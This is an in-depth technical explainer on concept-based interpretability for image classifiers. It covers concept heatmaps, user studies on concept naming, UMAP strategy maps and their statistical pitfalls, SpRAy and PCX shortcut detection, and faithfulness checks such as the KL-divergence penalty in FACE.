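In the earlier St Bernard example, the grass concept had a value of zero per unit for the class, so its heatmap could cover the lawn in bright colours while the lawn contributed nothing through that concept. For a concept with a negative value, the brightest pixels lower the class score. At the penultimate layer, an analyst can correct for this by multiplying each concept's map by vᵢ · w. The sum of these maps over all concepts won't exactly match the class's own heatmap, because some pixels affect the score through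 the residual. In the running example, the two concepts account for 1.17 of the 2 points that the third entry adds to the logit.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *ConEx*. Their method maps where a concept is present, then multiplies this map by a map of what is relevant to the class, so an area stays bright only if both maps mark it. The product helps find the important part of a picture, but it hides even clearly present concepts if they are irrelevant to the class. The two maps are therefore more informative side by side.

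A concept's location is also uncertain, because the pixels that can influence a grid cell (its receptive field) cover a much larger area than the square the heatmap assigns to it. In the last block of a ResNet50, the receptive field covers practically the whole image, although nearby pixels usually have more influence. A cell over the astronaut's legs may therefore respond partly to the ground beside them. An ICE map shows where in the grid the network holds the information, which may not be where in the photograph it came from. Tracing gradients back to the pixels addresses this but makes the maps noisier.

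In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid the approximation by using B-cos layers, which, unlike the layers of an ordinary ResNet50, also allow an exact decomposition from a concept back to the pixels. They remove the constants from the autoencoder that extracts the concepts, so that a concept's strength is exactly the sum of contributions from individual pixels. If the contributions around a wheel add up to 60% of the wheel concept's strength, that figure is exact. Like FaCT's contributions to the logit, though, it doesn't predict what would happen if someone erased the wheel.

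### Whether people see the same thing

Researchers have tested these displays on people in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the intruder test for ACE, participants found the odd image out 99% of the time, so the segments in each concept clearly looked alike. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed 30 people four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and the participants chose the concept as the more meaningful set in 95.6% of cases.

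An intruder test doesn't show what people think the group has in common. In one example from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), which reports a study with 72 users, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "mammal" and someone who thinks it is "pale fur" would both answer correctly.

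People find it harder to match a highlighted concept to the right candidate. Zhang and colleagues showed people one image with a highlighted concept and asked which of five candidate concepts from the same class it matched, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They assigned 157 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three factorisation methods (NMF, clustering and PCA) and three pairings of network and data set. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, people were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. NMF's lead over PCA was statistically significant for all three pairings, but its lead over clustering was significant for only one.

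For the same ResNet50, participants who saw PCA's concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF's, yet they rated their confidence just as high, at 78%. An analyst's confidence about what a concept means is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Grobrügge and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues repeated the matching task with newer methods, on 41 and 58 people. Each participant saw concepts from three methods:

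| Correct matches | Grobrügge and colleagues | Elisha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' new method | 70% (HU-MCD) | 72% (ConEx) |
| ACE | 43% | 58% |
| MCD | 31% | 34% |

ACE's concepts scored almost perfectly in the intruder test but much worse here, because people had to tell several concepts of one class apart, as readers of a strategy map must. In the first study, people also called only 67% of HU-MCD's concepts and 50% of MCD's recognisable. MCD's matching score was low because many of its concepts for a class looked alike. The 15-point gap between ACE's two results shows how much such scores depend on the classes and the setup. They are therefore useful for comparing methods within one study but not between studies.

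Heatmaps on the example images can help people interpret a concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of FaCT's concepts on a five-point scale, with and without heatmaps. For early-layer concepts that were hard to interpret from the images alone, heatmaps raised the average rating by about half a point. The gains were largest for a few simple patterns that are hard to spot in a set of varied photographs, such as upward-facing curves, whose average rating rose by 2.5 points. Higher ratings may not mean better understanding, though, because the ICE study shows that people can feel they understand a concept when they don't.

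### Whether the pictures help people predict the classifier

The husky and wolf test by Fel, Picard and colleagues was part of a larger experiment that came closer to practical use. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images, each with the classifier's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the classifier's answer for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy over the three sessions divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

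There were three tasks: finding a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning the visual cues by which a classifier sorts leaves, and understanding the errors of a classifier of kit foxes and red foxes. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation for one task. Group sizes are in brackets:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 (32) | 1.15 (32) | 0.87 (22) |
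| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 (22) | 1.12 (31) | 0.88 (26) |
| ACE | 1.15 (22) | 1.05 (24) | 0.78 (31) |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the best of six heatmap methods for each task. The paper gives a total of 84 participants for the husky task, but the three groups add up to 76.

In the husky and wolf task, people were right 62% of the time on average without explanations and 94% with the full CRAFT explanation. Heatmaps contributed a good part of this gain, since concepts alone scored clearly lower. Grad-CAM, which provides heatmaps without concepts, scored 1.34, almost as much as CRAFT's concepts without heatmaps. Knowing where to look seems to have been about as useful in this task as knowing what to look for, and the combination was better than either.

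For leaves, the full explanation scored only 0.02 above the best ordinary heatmaps, a difference too small to mean much with groups of this size. For foxes, none of the explanations helped, and people with CRAFT explanations averaged 52%, close to guessing between two answers, compared with 60% for people without explanations. With 22 people in the group, the drop may be chance, but the result doesn't support using concepts for subtle errors like these. This matters for strategy maps because people often use them to understand why a network confuses two similar classes.

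The test also doesn't check whether people understood the concepts correctly. Suppose a classifier responds to snow, but a participant thinks it responds to pale backgrounds. The participant will correctly predict nearly all of the classifier's answers and still have the wrong explanation.

### Naming

The name is the last part added to the explanation and often the most influential, because it appears in the map's legend and readers remember it. Naming is also the step most open to confirmation bias. An analyst who already knows that the network predicted "shovel" looks at the crops with shovels in mind and can easily label trousers in the snow "ski pants". Someone who didn't know the class might have written "padded fabric" or "legs". Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias.

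People's one-word descriptions of the same image segments vary. Ghorbani and colleagues report that an average of 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and that the two most common words together covered 77% of the answers. For one set of segments, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person", and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These descriptions imply different behavior by the network. If it responds to faces, it should ignore a person seen from behind.

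*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) notes that user studies have concentrated on concrete concepts, such as the shape of a beak, and leave open how well people interpret concepts that involve actions or relations.

Automatic naming removes the analyst's expectations but brings in those of another model. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses CLIP:

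1. Collect images that express the concept and images that do not.
2. Compute CLIP's representation of each image and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Compute CLIP's representation of each of 20,000 common English words and score it with the same classifier.
4. Use the word with the highest score as the name.

This procedure always returns a word, even if none fits. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect, which also chooses from common English words, to the concepts from their example, a basketball picture classified as volleyball. The labels "balls" and "jerseys" matched the researchers' own reading. But CLIP-Dissect labelled the concept they read as a person in a shirt "rugby", and the one they read as limbs "flexible". These words were already the best of the top three suggestions for each concept.

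Automatic names are also hard to check. *CFM* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a photograph contains the thing a concept is named after. Its names scored 42.8 percentage points higher than randomly chosen ones. But a name can pass this test by accident. Most espresso photographs contain a cup, so "cup" would usually pass as the name of a concept that responds to foam.

Some newer methods start from named concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses CLIP to score how strongly each named concept is present in each image. With these scores fixed as the coefficients, it learns the concept vectors that best fit the classifier's activations. The usual factorisation instead derives the coefficients from the classifier and names the concepts last. The method was as faithful as the most faithful earlier one on ImageNet and on a collection of scenes, so starting from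 words need not make an explanation less faithful. But a pattern can't become its own concept if the vocabulary has no word for it.

*ConEx* also starts from words, with a language model proposing attributes for each class. It keeps only concepts that a segmentation network finds in at least 15% of the class's images, and it checks how well they cover the object. This approach is questionable for finding shortcuts, because dirt around a shovel lies outside the object and a language model may not propose ski pants at all. TCAV can also miss shortcuts that were not proposed as concepts.

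*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, warns that generated names can sound plausible on weak evidence. It checks whether the displayed examples support the name, and separately changes the concept's strength to see whether the prediction depends on it. Separating these checks would also help with image classifiers. An analyst could give people only the name "ski pants" and ask them to pick out the crops with high coefficients from a new set covering the full range of coefficients. If they succeed, the name describes the concept well, but finding out whether ski pants themselves make the network more likely to predict "shovel" requires tests that edit the images.

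## Drawing the strategy map and reading it

A class with 1,000 images and 25 concepts has 25,000 importance scores, one for each concept in each image. A strategy map reduces them to one position and one colour per image.

### From scores to a picture

Fel, Boutin and colleagues draw the map in four steps:

1. For each image, list the contributions of all concepts to the class score. This list is the image's importance vector.
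2. Use UMAP to turn each importance vector into two coordinates.
3. Colour each point by the largest entry in its vector.
4. For each concept, calculate its prevalence, which is the share of images in which its entry is the largest, and its reliability, which is the network's accuracy on those images.

UMAP affects only the positions. The colours, prevalence and reliability come from the full vectors and would stay the same in any other layout.

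UMAP first finds each image's nearest neighbours among the importance vectors, 15 by default. It links each image to these neighbours, giving a link more weight if the two images are close compared with the typical distances in their neighbourhood. It then moves the points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen others apart, until the layout settles.

Two images with the same mix of concepts can be far apart because the network responded more strongly to one of them. For example, an image with the contributions (8, 6) has the same mix as one with (4, 3), but the distance between them is 5, while an image with a different mix, (7, 2), is only 4.1 away from the first. An analyst who cares only about the mix can divide each vector by its sum before running UMAP.

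The LENS Project colours a concept only if it ranks first in at least ten images. Ten images are less than 1% of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in an ImageNet class, but 20% of the 50 validation photographs. A shortcut that ranks first in nine images gets no colour, whichever set is used.

Global importance, which on LENS is a concept's average share of the logit, can differ greatly from prevalence. A concept that ranks a close second in importance in every image has a prevalence of zero, although it may account for a large part of the class score.

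LENS has another two-dimensional plot in which the points are concepts instead of images. There, closeness means that two concept vectors have similar directions.

### The lemon map

The lemon map of Fel, Boutin and colleagues has four coloured groups, which they describe as peel texture, the wedge shape of a lemon, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. Peel texture ranks first in 90% of the images. The pile has a reliability of only 40%. Each of the researchers' main statements about this map combines a measurement with an interpretation:

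| Statement | What they measured | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Peel texture is the main strategy | One concept vector contributes most in 90% of the images | The vector represents peel texture |
| Piles of round, yellow objects are unreliable evidence | The network is right on 40% of the images in which another vector contributes most | The vector represents such piles, and they cause the errors |
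| The network took an orange for a lemon because of its peel | The network answered "lemon", and the "peel" vector contributed most | The peel produced the answer |
| The network took a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape | The network answered "lemon", and the "wedge" vector contributed most | The shape produced the answer |

To explain the orange fully, the analyst would also need the contributions to the lead over "orange".

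The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how many images it is based on. If the map contained 1,000 images, the three smaller groups would contain only 100 in total. Four correct answers out of ten and 40 out of 100 both give 40%, but the first is much weaker evidence.

Reliability also depends on the labels. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found ImageNet training images of tigers labelled "tiger cat", which is a striped domestic cat, and of buses labelled "passenger car", which is a railway carriage. If a network classifies one of these tigers as a "tiger cat", the answer counts as correct, so a concept that responds to tigers could look highly reliable on the "tiger cat" map.

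### Ten images worked through

Suppose a class has ten images and two concepts. The first three images are from the running example. The last column shows whether the network's answer matches the label.

| Image | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Largest | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | Concept 1 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Concept 1 | no |
| 3 | 0.67 | 6.5 | Concept 2 | yes |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | Concept 1 | yes |
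| 5 | 6 | 1 | Concept 1 | yes |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | Concept 1 | yes |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Concept 1 | yes |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | Concept 1 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Concept 2 | no |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | Concept 2 | no |

Concept 1 ranks first in seven images and concept 2 in three, so their prevalences are 70% and 30%. The network classifies six of the seven and one of the three correctly, so their reliabilities are 86% and 33%. Excluding the residual, concept 1 contributes 63% of the summed logits and concept 2 37%.

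Three images are too few to show that concept 2 misleads the network. If the network were right on 80% of all such images, a random three would include at most one correct answer about 10% of the time, and if it were right on only 10%, a random three would include at least one correct answer 27% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for one correct answer out of three runs from 1% to 91%, so almost any true rate is compatible with the result.

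Even the difference between the two concepts could easily be chance. Randomly distributing the seven correct answers among the ten images would produce a gap at least this large 18% of the time.

More images narrow the interval. With 10 correct out of 30, the interval is 17% to 53%, and with 100 out of 300, it is 28% to 39%. A map should therefore show how many images each reliability score is based on, and preferably the interval as well.

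### Near ties

Images 1 and 2 have the same colour, although concept 1 leads by 8 to 0 in the first and only by 4 to 3 in the second. If concept 2 contributed slightly more than 4 to image 2, the prevalences would change to 60% for concept 1 and 40% for concept 2. The network misclassified image 2, so concept 1's reliability would rise from 86% to 100% and concept 2's would fall from 33% to 25%.

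Comparing each image with the class average instead of zero is enough to cause this switch.

Near ties are probably common on real maps, because many concepts contribute to each image. If an image has eleven active concepts, one that supplies 12% of the score ranks first when the other ten supply 8.8% each. The image's point then gets the same colour as it would if that concept supplied 90%.

The analyst can show the difference by fading each point according to its margin, which is the gap between the two largest contributions divided by the largest. The margin is 100% for image 1 and 25% for image 2. Recalculating prevalence without the images with small margins also helps. If the result changes a lot, the colours depend heavily on near ties.

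### Distances and cluster sizes

UMAP makes groups easy to see, but the gaps between them and the areas they cover are not measurements. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), methods of this kind are designed to keep neighbours together, whatever the original distances between them. The review adds that UMAP pulls points together more strongly than the older t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced. A wide gap on a strategy map may therefore correspond to a small difference in importance.

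jlmelville, in *The distill publication How to Use t-SNE*, tested UMAP on artificial data. It did not reproduce the relative densities of clusters, and it drew a cluster of 1,000 points larger than an equally dense one of 100. A large coloured area on a strategy map may thus reflect the number of images, but it doesn't show that their importance vectors vary more.

The UMAP developers are more positive about distances, and in umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* they describe meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites 2023 work by Chari and Pachter that found high distortion in both t-SNE and UMAP plots of genetic data from single cells. The plots often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters.

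The layout can also change from one run to the next. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) compares UMAP plots of the same data, drawn with the same default settings. Points from one class appear in the middle of another in one plot but not in a second. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) found that default layouts from different random starting positions did not resemble each other, although a modified attraction force made them much more alike.

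Fixing the random seed makes a plot repeatable, but it only reproduces one of the possible layouts. A better check is to redraw the map with several seeds and several numbers of neighbours. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared in all the plots. Such a strict test can also remove some small groups that are real, but it protects well against naming a group that is only an accident of the layout.

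Analysts should compute clusters and distances from the importance vectors instead of the plotted points. *ibUMAP* (2026), which introduces a version of UMAP with more consistent layouts, warns that clusters computed from a layout can change between runs even if the layout looks much the same. In the ten-image example, the average vectors of the two groups are (6.1, 1.4) and (1.2, 5.8), which are 6.6 logit units apart.

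A map of only two concepts does not need UMAP, because the two contributions can serve as the axes. The same kind of plot works for any two concepts from a larger map, and its distances have a clear meaning. It leaves out the other concepts, so an analyst may need several plots.

### Clusters and mechanisms

At the penultimate layer, the network uses the same procedure for every group, although the word "strategy" suggests otherwise. It multiplies the activations by the same weights and adds up the results. The groups differ in what their images contain. The network may process them differently in earlier layers, but a map of the last layer can't show this.

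A group may not be separate from its neighbours. Suppose the espresso photographs range smoothly from mostly foam to mostly coffee. The colours would still change abruptly where coffee overtakes foam, and UMAP might add a gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports that UMAP made clusters of activations more compact in a network that processes radio signals, but that these clusters matched the signals' physical properties less well than clusters found without UMAP. The researchers suspect that UMAP had split a continuous range.

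To check for a real gap, the analyst can subtract one concept's contribution from the other's for each image and draw a histogram of the differences. Two peaks with few images between them suggest two groups, while a single broad hump suggests an arbitrary border.

Finding differences in how a classifier processes images requires data from several layers. *Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters the activations separately at each of several layers and records the sequence of clusters that each image passes through. Images that end in the same cluster can have different paths. Different paths are better evidence of different processing than different colours on a strategy map, but they are still correlational, and the clusters at each layer may be as arbitrary as those on the map.

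### Reliability and missed images

If a map includes only images that the network assigned to the class, reliability is the same as precision, the share of those assignments that are correct. It doesn't account for lemons that the network missed. Suppose the wedge concept ranks first in 100 correctly recognised lemons, 10 other images misclassified as lemons, and 150 missed lemons. Its reliability on the map is 100 out of 110, or 91%, but its recall, the share of lemons with the wedge ranked first that the network recognises, is only 100 out of 250, or 40%.

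Calling the score "precision" would prevent the confusion. An analyst who has also scored the missed lemons can report recall next to it.

Precision also depends on how common the other classes are. If a group contains 90 lemons and 10 oranges, its precision is 90%. At a fruit stall where oranges are ten times as common relative to lemons, the same network would produce 100 false alarms for every 90 correct answers, and precision would fall to 47%. An analyst who knows the class proportions where the network will be used can reweight the images to match.

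### Grouping heatmaps instead of concepts

Researchers were grouping a classifier's predictions by strategy before concept-based maps existed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups heatmaps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions. SpRAy looks for classifiers that likewise get the right answer from the wrong cue:

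1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, so that the values of all the pixels add up to the score.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same size, 20 by 20 in the main experiments.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them.
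4. Use the eigenvalues from this clustering to decide which classes and groups to inspect.
5. If desired, draw the groups with t-SNE.

The eigenvalues come from the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and zeros elsewhere, and the diagonal of D holds each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If there are four heatmaps, with links only between the first and second and between the third and fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Linking the second and third as well changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.59 to 2 still suggests two loosely connected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, called eigengaps, using a rescaled version of L.

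They applied SpRAy to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 9,963 images. One was a deep network and the other an older Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patches of an image and computes a weighted sum. Both recognised horses about equally well. For the Fisher vector classifier, however, SpRAy found four groups of horse images. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

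About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

The researchers had already noticed the tag while looking through individual heatmaps, so finding it again was mainly a test of SpRAy. SpRAy also revealed a pattern in the deep network that nobody had spotted in an earlier manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes. For some aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders. The researchers had made rectangular photographs square by copying the edge pixels outwards, which often left smooth blue strips around aeroplanes. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score, and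 adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things tended to raise it.

The two groups for the source tag also show that one cue can produce two clusters, probably because shrinking upright and wide photographs to the same square distorted the tag differently. Counting clusters would have suggested four strategies, although two relied on the same text.

### Location or content

SpRAy is good at finding cues that stay in one place, such as a tag in a corner or a strip along an edge. CRAFT could easily miss both because it averages over positions. A concept for smooth blue areas would combine the real sky with the artificial border. A small tag may affect only one of the 49 positions in a ResNet50's final grid, and after averaging it may be so faint that the dictionary leaves it in the residual.

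Concepts work better than heatmaps for cues whose position varies between images. Lemon peel on the left of one photograph and on the right of another produces different heatmaps but can have the same concept coefficient. Conversely, foam and latte art both lie in the middle of the cup, so their heatmaps may look alike even if they belong to different concepts.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet and also applied it to relevance scores inside the network. They measured how clearly the clusters separated at each layer. The clusters for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the pixel level. The clearest laptop cluster contained almost identical pictures of one computer from the same angle, and the images in the clearest mountain bike cluster had a distinctive grey border and a watermark. The clusters for "swimming trunks"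 separated best at an intermediate layer, where one cluster consisted of images showing men's bare upper bodies.

That cluster was only the third most distinct. The two ahead of it contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so the clearest cluster is not necessarily a shortcut. Anders and colleagues also trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of a different digit for each network. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six digits. It found nothing for the digit 8, although the network often classified other digits as 8 when the researchers coloured them the same way. A map without a suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that the network has no shortcut.

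Researchers still use SpRAy, for example on Alzheimer's disease classifiers (2025). *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) stresses that, with clusters from either heatmaps or scores inside the network, a person must still judge whether an unusual cluster is a valid strategy or a shortcut.

### Prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues' method, PCX, is closer to a strategy map. It also gives each image a vector of concept importances, but it finds groups in the full vectors rather than on a plot. For each class, it fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds that together describe how the vectors are distributed. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical pattern of concept use. PCX treats every neuron as a concept, so it has no residual, but many of its concepts may be hard to interpret.

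Comparing an image with a prototype shows how the image is unusual. In the ten-image example, the average vector of the images led by concept 1 is (6.1, 1.4). Image 2, with (4, 3), has 2.1 less of concept 1 and 1.6 more of concept 2, so the two concepts are nearly tied, which the image's colour does not show. In one of the researchers' examples, the classifier relied more on water and less on red for a particular flamingo picture than for the typical one.

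PCX also revealed shortcuts. The most characteristic concept of the "carton" prototype was a grey watermark with Chinese characters. One group of outliers showed cats sitting in cartons, and features of the cats had raised the score for "carton". These images got their own prototype only when the researchers allowed more prototypes per class, so the number of strategies depended partly on that setting. More prototypes described the images better but were less stable when the data changed.

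One of their tests supports arranging strategy maps by importance instead of activation. They fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes and checked how often new images matched their own class's prototype. With importance scores, 56 to 71% of them matched, depending on the network, compared with 25 to 42% with average activations. Guessing would give 12.5%. The test used known classes, though, and strategies within one class may be harder to separate.

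*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses PCX to flag unusual predictions. The main practical difficulty with PCX is that it needs a lot of data. Each cloud needs a covariance matrix to describe how concepts vary together, and for a layer with 512 neurons this matrix has more than 130,000 separate entries. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few images. With the 25 concepts of a CRAFT dictionary, the matrix would have only 325 entries, so fitting prototypes to the importance vectors of a strategy map should be much easier.

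## Checking that the concepts preserve the classifier's decision

A strategy map divides up the score of a rebuilt activation. If the network predicts a different class from that activation than from the original, the map does not explain the network's actual decision. The first check is therefore to compute the rebuilt activation uVᵀ for every image, pass it through g and compare the predicted class with the original one.

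### Classifying again from the rebuilt activations

In the running example, the two concepts rebuild images 1 and 2 exactly, so their predictions can't change. Image 3 loses a residual of length 0.82, or about 16% of the length of its activation. With the same rival class as before, the logits are:

| Image 3 | Class | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Rebuilt activation | 7.17 | 8.23 | −1.07 |

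The prediction switches to the rival class. A residual of this length can change the lead by at most 2.15, its length times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors (0.82 × 2.64). Image 2 leads by 3.2, so no residual of this length could have switched its class, whatever its direction. Image 3's lead was almost zero.

In real networks, residuals are much larger relative to the activation (57% of it for NMF on a ResNet50), though in many photographs the top class also leads by more. Predictions are most likely to change for images that the network nearly assigned to another class, which are often the ones an analyst wants to understand. An average over the whole class can hide these images. It is better to report agreement separately for each colour on the map and for the network's mistakes, and to mark the images whose prediction changed.

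The network's answers after reconstruction should be compared with its original answers, not with the labels. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and reconstruction makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays at 80% even though 20 answers have changed.

Even a useless dictionary can achieve perfect agreement. Suppose the two concepts are replaced with a single one, (2, 2, 2.33), the average of the three activations. Every rebuilt activation is then a multiple of this average, and the classifier assigns all three images to their original class, so the single concept passes the check that the two-concept dictionary failed on image 3. But it gives images 1 and 2 the same coefficient, 0.94, and a map drawn from it would have only one colour. All the images on a strategy map share a predicted class, so a dictionary can preserve that class by rebuilding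 every activation as a typical one for the class.

### Comparing the probabilities

A stricter check compares the probabilities of all classes before and after reconstruction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p holds the original probabilities and q those from the rebuilt activation, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c · ln(p_c / q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

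If the class and its rival are the only two classes, the original probabilities for image 3 are 60% and 40%. The two-concept dictionary changes them to 26% and 74%, a divergence of 0.26. The single average concept changes them to 99% and 1%, a divergence of 1.07. The average concept leaves the predicted class the same but turns a close decision into near certainty, and the comparison of predicted classes does not detect this change.

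Divergence also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits in the example by ten would lower the two-concept divergence from 0.26 to 0.003, but the prediction would still change. The same problem may affect *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, which rebuilds CLIP's answers from thousands of named concepts. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the divergence was only 0.00008, yet the predicted class matched CLIP's for just 72% of images. So many predictions could change with such a small divergence only if CLIP's probabilities for the leading classes were almost equal. A map should therefore come with both the divergence and the percentage of matching predictions, and divergences from different networks are hard to compare.

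Kumar and Ahuja used their SURF test, which predicts each class's logit from that class's own concepts and importance scores, to benchmark seven extraction methods on their ResNet50 for everyday objects, with five concepts per class. The four methods below usually got the top class right but ranked the other classes poorly:

| | Same top class | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.09 |
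| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.37 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts rebuild images of other classes badly. This matters less for a strategy map, which contains only images that the network assigned to one class. The test also puts CRAFT at a disadvantage because CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and need not add up to a logit. If an analyst uses vᵢ · w as the importance instead, the predicted logit equals the rebuilt logit apart from the constant b, and the test becomes a form of reclassification.

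### FACE: adding the classifier to the factorisation

Because ordinary NMF ignores the class weights, it would extract exactly the same concepts if someone shuffled them. Bhusal and colleagues address this in *FACE* by adding the divergence to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(g(A)‖g(UVᵀ)), with no negative entries in U or V

Here g includes the softmax step. The number λ sets how much a change in the predictions counts compared with an error in the activations. The standard NMF update rules no longer work with the extra term, so the researchers adjust U and V by gradient descent and set any negative entries to zero after each step. The network stays unchanged.

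The theoretical guarantee comes from Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p_c − q_c| ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q))

For image 3, the two probabilities change by 0.69 in total, which is within the bound of 0.72. The inequality applies to any dictionary, including one from ordinary NMF. FACE's contribution is to try to make the divergence small, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed.

A small divergence guarantees the same prediction only if the network was confident enough. For the prediction to change, the probabilities must change in total by at least the gap between the top two classes. In image 3 that gap is 0.20, so the bound would rule out a change only if the divergence were below 0.02. FACE achieves a divergence of roughly 0.22 on ImageNet, and at that level the bound rules out a change only for images whose top class leads by more than 66 percentage points.

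Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2, with 25 concepts per class. They used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 images of everyday scenes from five COCO classes, and 4,000 portraits from CelebA, which they sorted by hair colour and hats. The networks had classified all these images correctly, so every error after reconstruction came from the dictionary.

On the ResNet-34, FACE kept every class at 100% accuracy. CRAFT's reconstructions kept only 40% for the COCO class "Train". For "English springer", CRAFT and ICE both kept the right answer but changed the probabilities considerably. The ImageNet averages were:

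| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, ResNet-34 (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Divergence, ResNet-34 (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Divergence, MobileNetV2 (lower is better) | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| Deletion, ResNet-34 (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Deletion, MobileNetV2 (higher is better) | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |

The deletion score here measures how much accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed, so a higher score is better, unlike in the version by Fel, Boutin and colleagues.

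On the ResNet-34, ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately but preserved the probabilities worst. This supports the main argument for FACE, that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee the same predictions.

The researchers also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Deletion and insertion scores rose steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. But in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, CRAFT and ICE improved only slightly with more concepts, or got worse. The right number of concepts therefore seems to depend on the test as well as the class.

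### How much FACE's results establish

FACE's advantage over CRAFT in divergence is large on the MobileNetV2 but small on the ResNet-34, where it is 0.220 against 0.240. It isn't clear that the penalty produces the gain, either. In an appendix, the researchers varied λ on ImageNet with the ResNet-34:

| λ | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ | 0.302 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.476 |
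| 100,000 | 1.744 |

Setting the penalty to 10⁻²⁵ practically switches it off, yet the divergence is the same as at 10⁻⁵, the recommended value for ImageNet. Stronger penalties increased the divergence. These figures are higher than the 0.220 in the main comparison, although the setup appears to be the same.

The starting point of the optimisation had a much larger effect. For the class "Golf", FACE reached a divergence of 1.49 from a random start and 0.09 from a start based on a singular value decomposition, which already captures the main structure of the activations. Starting from the decomposition also raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. Part of FACE's advantage over the other methods could therefore come from how it searches for a solution.

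One result does suggest that the penalty matters. Replacing the divergence with the squared error of the logits raised the final divergence from 0.220 to 0.315. Running FACE with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged would be the clearest way to settle the question. Shuffling the final layer's weights would be another test, since a penalty with a real effect should then produce different concepts.

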